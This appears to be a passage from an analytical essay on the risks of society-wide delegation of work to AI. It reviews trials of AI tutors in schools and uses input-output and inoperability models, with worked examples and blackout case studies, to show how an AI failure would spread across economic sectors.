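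Suppose, though, that AI caused the whole gap and that the gap lasts. Suppose also that a profession has 1,000 people, with 25 joining each year at age 22 and each working for 40 years. If the number joining falls by 19 per cent and stays there, the profession shrinks to about 810 people over 40 years, which leaves fewer teachers but still a good many. If nobody joins, 500 people are left after 20 years, the youngest of them 42, and none after 40. Present figures are much closer to the first case. They also don't show where the missing beginners went, and some may be learning the same skills at smaller firms.

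### What pupils learn from an AI tutor

Schools are easier to study than workplaces, because researchers can choose at random which pupils get the AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a trial of GPT-4 for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. One group practised with only their books and notes, and another with an ordinary chatbot. A third used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and that teachers had supplied with solutions and common mistakes.

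Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than those with books, and pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more. In a later exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot, which let them copy answers, scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used books. *The enrichment paradox* counts this drop as forgetting. Those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the book group, so their large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

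Other trials found gains. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group work, with the two groups swapping formats in the second week. The median student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in about 49 minutes instead of 60. The researchers had written step-by-step solutions into the tutor, so the result depends on expert preparation. They tested students straight after each lesson, so the study doesn't show how much students remembered months later.

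In a longer World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary school pupils used Microsoft's chatbot after school for six weeks with a teacher's guidance. They scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than pupils who had not taken part, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may come from the additional hours.

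The successful tutors all relied on people who knew the subject and either wrote the solutions or were present in the classroom, so it also matters how much of their own work teachers delegate. In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 60 per cent of American schoolteachers had used AI for their work in the past school year, and about a third used it every week. The weekly users thought it saved them almost six hours a week, mostly on jobs such as preparing lessons and worksheets. These teachers still teach a class every day, so they keep practising the part of the work that would be hardest to replace. But a teacher who stops marking essays may become slower to notice what a pupil has misunderstood.

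AI can also help weak teachers more than strong ones. Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 900 mathematics tutors, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested what to say next. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The trial did not establish whether those tutors would still teach better than before if they lost the assistant.

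### An AI tutor as the reservoir

These trials support a serious objection to the worry about teachers. An AI system that had taken over a country's work might also be the best teacher the country ever had. Past programmes, such as Training Within Industry in wartime America, had to ration their teachers, but the number of AI tutors is limited only by the supply of computing. In the earlier example of a million bookkeepers, a tutor for every learner would let everyone finish in the first year instead of the third. If the training took four years, everyone would finish in four years instead of up to twelve.

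An AI tutor could adapt to each person, work at any hour and explain an obsolete method from its manuals. It might also capture some of what experts know but never write down. The conclusion to Ide's 2026 revision raises the possibility that AI could let novices learn from a much wider range of examples than any one mentor could show them. A country could use such a tutor to maintain a reserve of skills cheaply before anything went wrong.

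The tutor could also be a different system from the one that failed. If an American company withdrew its best model, an open-weight model on a school's own computers might still teach bookkeeping well. A government that banned AI from running power stations could still let it teach the engineers who replaced it. The objection is strongest when a country has lost or given up AI as a worker but still has it as a teacher.

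If AI had stopped altogether, it could not teach anyone, and people would have only what they had printed or saved. If a government had instead switched off AI in tax offices because it made subtle errors, AI tutors might still be available, but pupils would have reason to doubt what the same kind of model taught them about tax. Beginners are badly placed to spot such errors, and even trained people struggle to. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study in which consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities did about 19 percentage points worse than those who worked without it. A country would need some experts to check the lessons, though far fewer than it would need to teach them.

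Some of the knowledge may be impossible to teach in lessons. Brookings discusses Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people acquire by immersion and can't fully explain. A tutor can describe how a weld should look, but the learner still needs metal, a torch and practice, just as a nurse in training still needs patients. The trials so far covered school and university subjects over days or weeks, and did not test whether an AI tutor could train an adult with no skill to do a skilled job alone.

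People might also ask less of their mentors once an AI expert is always available. The 2025 version of Ide's paper found that such systems could make up for some of the skill people failed to acquire when young, but could also weaken beginners' reasons to learn by doing. A population that had relied on AI would have little habit of learning from it, even though it could teach them very well.

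## How a loss in one sector spreads to others

While people retrained, a society taking its work back from AI would have to live on what its intact sectors could spare. But even a sector whose staff still know their jobs can stop if a supplier stops, as many factories did after the Soviet Union broke up. To estimate how far such losses spread, economists use models built on tables of who sells what to whom.

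### Who sells to whom

An input-output table lists every industry twice, once as a seller and once as a buyer. An industry's row shows where its output went during a year, and its column shows what it bought. Leontief, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on these tables, called a detailed one a "laboriously compiled collection of statistical data" in *Some Basic Problems of Empirical Input-Output Analysis* (1955). The official American tables distinguish nearly 500 industries. The small table below is invented, with amounts in millions of dollars.

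| Seller | To AI services | To logistics | To food retail | To final customers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | 0 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Logistics | 3 | 0 | 120 | 177 | 300 |
| Food retail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Logistics firms here spend $30 million on AI to produce $300 million of transport and warehousing, so each dollar of output takes 10 cents of AI. Food retailers spend 24 cents on logistics and 2 cents on AI for every dollar of sales. Leontief's method assumes that these proportions stay fixed. If shoppers buy $100 million less food, retailers buy $24 million less logistics and $2 million less AI. The logistics firms in turn buy $2.4 million less AI, and so on in ever smaller rounds. In symbols,

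x = Tx + f

where x is each industry's output, T holds the fixed proportions, and f is what final customers buy.

### The inoperability model

In 2001 Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang adapted this method to study failures of infrastructure. Their model measures inoperability, the fraction of its normal output that a sector cannot produce, from 0 (normal) to 1 (stopped). Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues (2005), in *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors*, based a version on the American national tables, and a companion paper applied it to attacks on electric power and telecommunications. The equation is

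q = Aq + c

Here q is the inoperability of each sector, c is the direct loss to each sector, and A is a table of how much each sector depends on each of the others. For logistics, a dependence of 0.5 on AI would mean losing half its output if AI stopped completely.

Suppose that AI services lose 0.6 of their output. Logistics depends on AI by 0.5, and food retail depends on AI by 0.2 and on logistics by 0.4. Then:

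- AI services: 0.6, the direct hit.
- Logistics: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
- Food retail: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24.

Half of the food retailers' loss reaches them through logistics. A supermarket that checked only its own use of AI would expect to lose 0.12 but would lose 0.24. The table shows what happens when firms have delegated less and the link between food and logistics stays at 0.4.

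| Dependence on AI | AI services | Logistics | Food retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics 0.5, food retail 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Logistics 0.5, food retail 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Logistics 0.1, food retail 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.024 |

In the middle row, food retailers use no AI and still lose 12 per cent of their output. Uneven adoption protects them only partly, because they share a supplier with everybody else. In the bottom row, where logistics firms have delegated little work to AI, food retailers lose a tenth as much output from the same AI failure as they do in the top row.

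Sectors can also depend on each other in a loop. If AI services needed logistics by 0.2, perhaps for spare parts, the losses would rise to 0.67, 0.33 and 0.27. Each round of damage to logistics would further damage AI services, and the losses would spread again, weaker each time. Adding up all the rounds gives the general solution, q = c + Ac + A²c + …, which is finite as long as each round is weaker than the one before. A fault in a model that many sectors share would appear in c as several direct hits at once.

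### How fast the sectors recover

The dynamic version of the model adds time:

dq/dt = k(Aq + c − q)

The term in brackets is the gap between a sector's present inoperability and the level implied by the direct hit and its suppliers' condition. The recovery rate, k, is how fast the sector closes that gap. Sellevåg (2021), in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences in a Total Defence*, a report for Norway's defence research institute, shows how to estimate k. An expert estimates how long a sector would take to recover from one level of inoperability to another. If going from 1 to 0.05 would take 30 days, then k = ln(1/0.05)/30, or about 0.1 a day.

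Suppose that the AI in the first example comes back and that all three sectors have this recovery rate.

| Days after AI returns | AI services | Logistics | Food retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Food retail loses the least at first and the most by the end, because it depends on logistics, which depends on AI. Sellevåg found a similar lag in a hypothetical case with 13 sectors, from hospitals to satellites. When one sector was disrupted for 12 hours, the effect on the others peaked 40 to 80 hours after the disruption began. When electricity was disrupted, the other sectors suffered about 5 per cent of the total damage during those 12 hours, but 37 per cent by the time every sector had recovered.

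The model also makes precise the premise that no sector can restart alone. Suppose two sectors, such as electricity and fuel, have both stopped, and each depends on the other by a. With the recovery rate above, both need 30/(1 − a) days to get back to 0.05. That is 30 days if a is 0, 60 days if a is 0.5 and 300 days if a is 0.9. They never recover only if a is exactly 1, so close dependence can make recovery very slow without making it impossible. In Sellevåg's case the strongest dependence between two sectors is 0.3, for air transport on satellites, but those figures describe outages of 6 to 12 hours, and a longer one would probably do more damage.

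### The help that the recovery rate takes for granted

Each sector's recovery rate, k, stays the same however badly the other sectors are doing. Poudineh and Jamasb (2017) explicitly assume in *Electricity Supply Interruptions* that a sector's resilience depends only on the sector itself. Suppliers' troubles still slow a sector down, through A, but the repair crews, the teachers and the surplus that feeds them are all part of k, which is constant. The model therefore assumes that help keeps coming, which the argument about simultaneous delegation disputes.

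One way to drop the assumption is to make the recovery rate proportional to how well the other sectors are working. If every sector starts with the same inoperability q and there are no other links between them, the recovery rate becomes k(1 − q), and the time to get back to 0.05 changes as follows.

| Starting inoperability in every sector | Days with a fixed rate | Days if the rate depends on the other sectors |
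|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 25 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 76 |
| 1.00 | 30 | Never |

In this calculation, recovery never happens if all help is lost, but it takes two and a half times as long if even 1 per cent of normal output remains. This supports the weak form of the argument, that recovery would be long and difficult. However, the calculation is too optimistic because it treats all help as equally useful. The figures in days are only illustrative, and if people had to relearn their trades, the same proportions might apply to years.

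### Estimates for internet and power failures

In the mid-2000s, Dynes, Andrijcic and Johnson used the model in *Costs to the U.S. Economy of Information Infrastructure Failures* to estimate what a cyberattack on one company would cost the surrounding region. In interviews, they asked managers at a manufacturer of car and electrical parts, at its suppliers and at an oil refinery how output would fall as an outage went on. They then converted each company's loss into a loss for its sector. For example, if a company lost 5 per cent of its sales and produced 7.5 per cent of the sector's regional output, the sector's direct loss was 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.00375, or 0.375 per cent of its regional output.

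| Company and failure | Loss from 3 days | Loss from 10 days | Loss elsewhere per dollar of direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical parts, no internet | $0 | $22.6 million | $0.76 |
| Car parts, no internet | $3.0 million | $65.2 million | $0.66 |
| Oil refinery, fault in safety controls | $96.8 million | $404.8 million | $0.44 |

An internet outage would have caused the refinery no losses, because it ordered its supplies by telephone weeks ahead and could take customers' orders the same way. The electrical business's suppliers knew its habits well enough to keep delivering without being asked, and its orders for large, rare items such as power-station transformers could go by fax. The car parts business told its suppliers exactly what to pack and when, so nothing would arrive without a message, and it kept only three to five days of stock. Even so, Dynes and colleagues expected people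 to find workarounds and hold output at about 80 per cent by the tenth day.

These losses were small partly because only one company had failed. Its telephones and its suppliers' systems still worked, and its staff knew how to place orders by hand. At a company whose AI did the ordering, there might be nobody who knew what to order, even if the telephones worked.

Power cuts reach more sectors at once. Poudineh and Jamasb modelled 101 sectors of the Scottish economy, including households. They estimated that each megawatt-hour of electricity not delivered costs society £4,300 in a one-minute cut and £8,100 in a cut of three hours or more. These figures include the value of lost leisure, assuming that 65 per cent of leisure needs electricity. The sectors that lost the largest share of their output were often not those that lost the most money. Coal mining ranked second by share of output lost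 but was not in the top ten by cost, while health care was in the top ten by cost but not by share of output lost.

Anderson and colleagues estimated that the power sector was 26 per cent inoperable on the first day of the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, 20 per cent on the second and 7 per cent on the third. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage Macroeconomic* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2025) reports that they estimated a total loss of up to $6.53 billion, of which $2.12 billion came directly from the loss of power. That is about $2 lost elsewhere for every dollar lost directly, roughly three times the ratio for car parts.

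### Customers mistaken for suppliers

Estimating a value for every link in A from physical connections takes a lot of work, so most researchers use national accounts instead. This changes what the numbers mean, because the dependence of logistics on AI becomes the share of logistics' output that AI companies buy. In the invented table, that is $3 million out of $300 million, or 0.01. A loss of 0.6 in AI services would then cause a loss of about 0.006 in logistics, compared with 0.30 in the earlier example. Food retail would lose nothing, because it sells nothing to either sector.

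The calculation counts losses that pass from customers back to their suppliers. It includes the loss to a lorry firm when an AI company that was its customer closes, but not the loss to a lorry firm that can't plan its routes without AI. The second kind of loss would matter far more in an AI failure. Coal mining ranked so high in Scotland mainly because power stations bought its coal, although a mine can presumably stockpile coal for a few hours. Poudineh and Jamasb partly made up for the missing effect by giving every sector an initial loss in proportion to the share of electricity in its output.

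Shares of spending are a poor guide to dependence on AI. Suppose a warehouse replaces planners who cost $2 million a year with an AI service that costs $100,000. It now depends on AI for all its planning, but its accounts show only a small purchase. If the price of the service then halves, the warehouse's spending on AI halves too, though it depends on AI as much as before. In the same way, AI's share of spending in the national accounts could fall steadily while the economy delegates more work to it.

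Some economists also doubt that the model adds anything to Leontief's. When A comes from national accounts, q is the loss of output in the standard model divided by normal output. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input-Output Model*, call it a straightforward application of the standard model, "albeit potentially very relevant", and suggest two other approaches for studying disasters. Okuyama and Yu (2019), in *Return of the inoperability*, describe the resulting unrest among researchers and propose keeping the concept of inoperability but giving it a new role. Measuring how far a sector has stopped is useful even if researchers abandon the equation.

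The direct hit is also limited in this version, because it has to be a fall in what final customers buy. AI services in the invented table sell only $60 million of their $100 million output to final customers, so their direct hit can't exceed 0.6. Giving all three sectors a direct hit of 1 would produce a loss of 152 per cent of output for AI services, because it would count their lost sales to other industries twice, once in the direct hit and again as those industries cut back.

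Even when used carefully, the model is less reliable for large shocks because they change the proportions it holds fixed. According to Sellevåg, researchers who use national accounts therefore often limit the direct loss to 0.1, which makes the method unsuitable for a major power failure. It would also be unsuitable for a 60 per cent loss of AI.

Sellevåg prefers to ask the people who run each service how it would be affected if another service failed. Operators usually know this well, though they know much less about how their own failure would affect others. The answers depend on how long the failure lasts, so Sellevåg recommends a separate set of numbers for each length of outage, from under two hours to more than a week. *Time-Varying Input-Output Inoperability Model* (Setola, Oliva and Conte, 2013) proposes a version of the model that changes over time. Asking operators would work less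 well after deep delegation, because they might not know how much the software did for them, like AccComp's accountants.

### When a missing input stops everything

A critical-input model treats one input as essential to every sector. In the version that Sprintson and Oughton used, if 10 per cent of electricity is missing, every sector loses 10 per cent of its output. In the three-sector example, a 0.6 loss of AI would cause a 0.6 loss in both logistics and food retail. Losing even a cheap input can therefore do great damage. Logistics firms buy 10 cents of AI for each dollar of output, so if nothing can replace it, each dollar of missing AI stops $10 of transport.

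Sprintson and Oughton compared this model with two others on three American blackouts. One was the inoperability model, and the other combined Leontief's model with its counterpart, the Ghosh model, which follows supply forward to users. They measured the lost electricity in three ways: by households cut off, by energy not delivered, and by how much darker the area looked to satellites at night. The table gives their estimates of the indirect loss to the American economy from the Texas blackouts of February 2021.

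| Model | Households cut off | Energy not delivered | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoperability | $45 million | $130 million | $100 million |
| Leontief and Ghosh | $118 million | $340 million | $262 million |
| Critical input | $5.8 billion | $16.8 billion | $13.0 billion |

The choice of data changes the result by a factor of about three, and the choice between the inoperability and critical-input models changes it by a factor of about 130.

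Independent figures do little to show which estimate is closer to the truth. Sprintson and Oughton cite a loss of $664 million from an earlier study, but that study also used an inoperability model. They also cite an official estimate of up to $27.2 billion, which probably includes damaged property. The critical-input model doesn't account for backup generators or for firms that change how they work, so Sprintson and Oughton consider it best suited to short outages.

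Other models try to allow for such adjustments. *Macroeconomic models for predicting indirect impacts of disasters* (Zhu, Avraam and Baker, 2024) reviews several of them. The adaptive regional input-output model includes stocks of goods and the ability of undamaged firms to produce more than usual. General-equilibrium models let prices rise and buyers switch to substitutes, but they assume supply matches demand, which may not be true after a disaster. Both kinds need more data than the inoperability model, and researchers often have to assume recovery rates or the ease of substitution because nobody has measured them.

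There is no measurement of how much of its normal work each sector could still do without AI. An electrical parts maker that could fall back on fax machines lost nothing over three days. A firm in the same trade that had let its ordering staff go would be closer to the critical-input model, but you could not tell the difference from its spending on AI.
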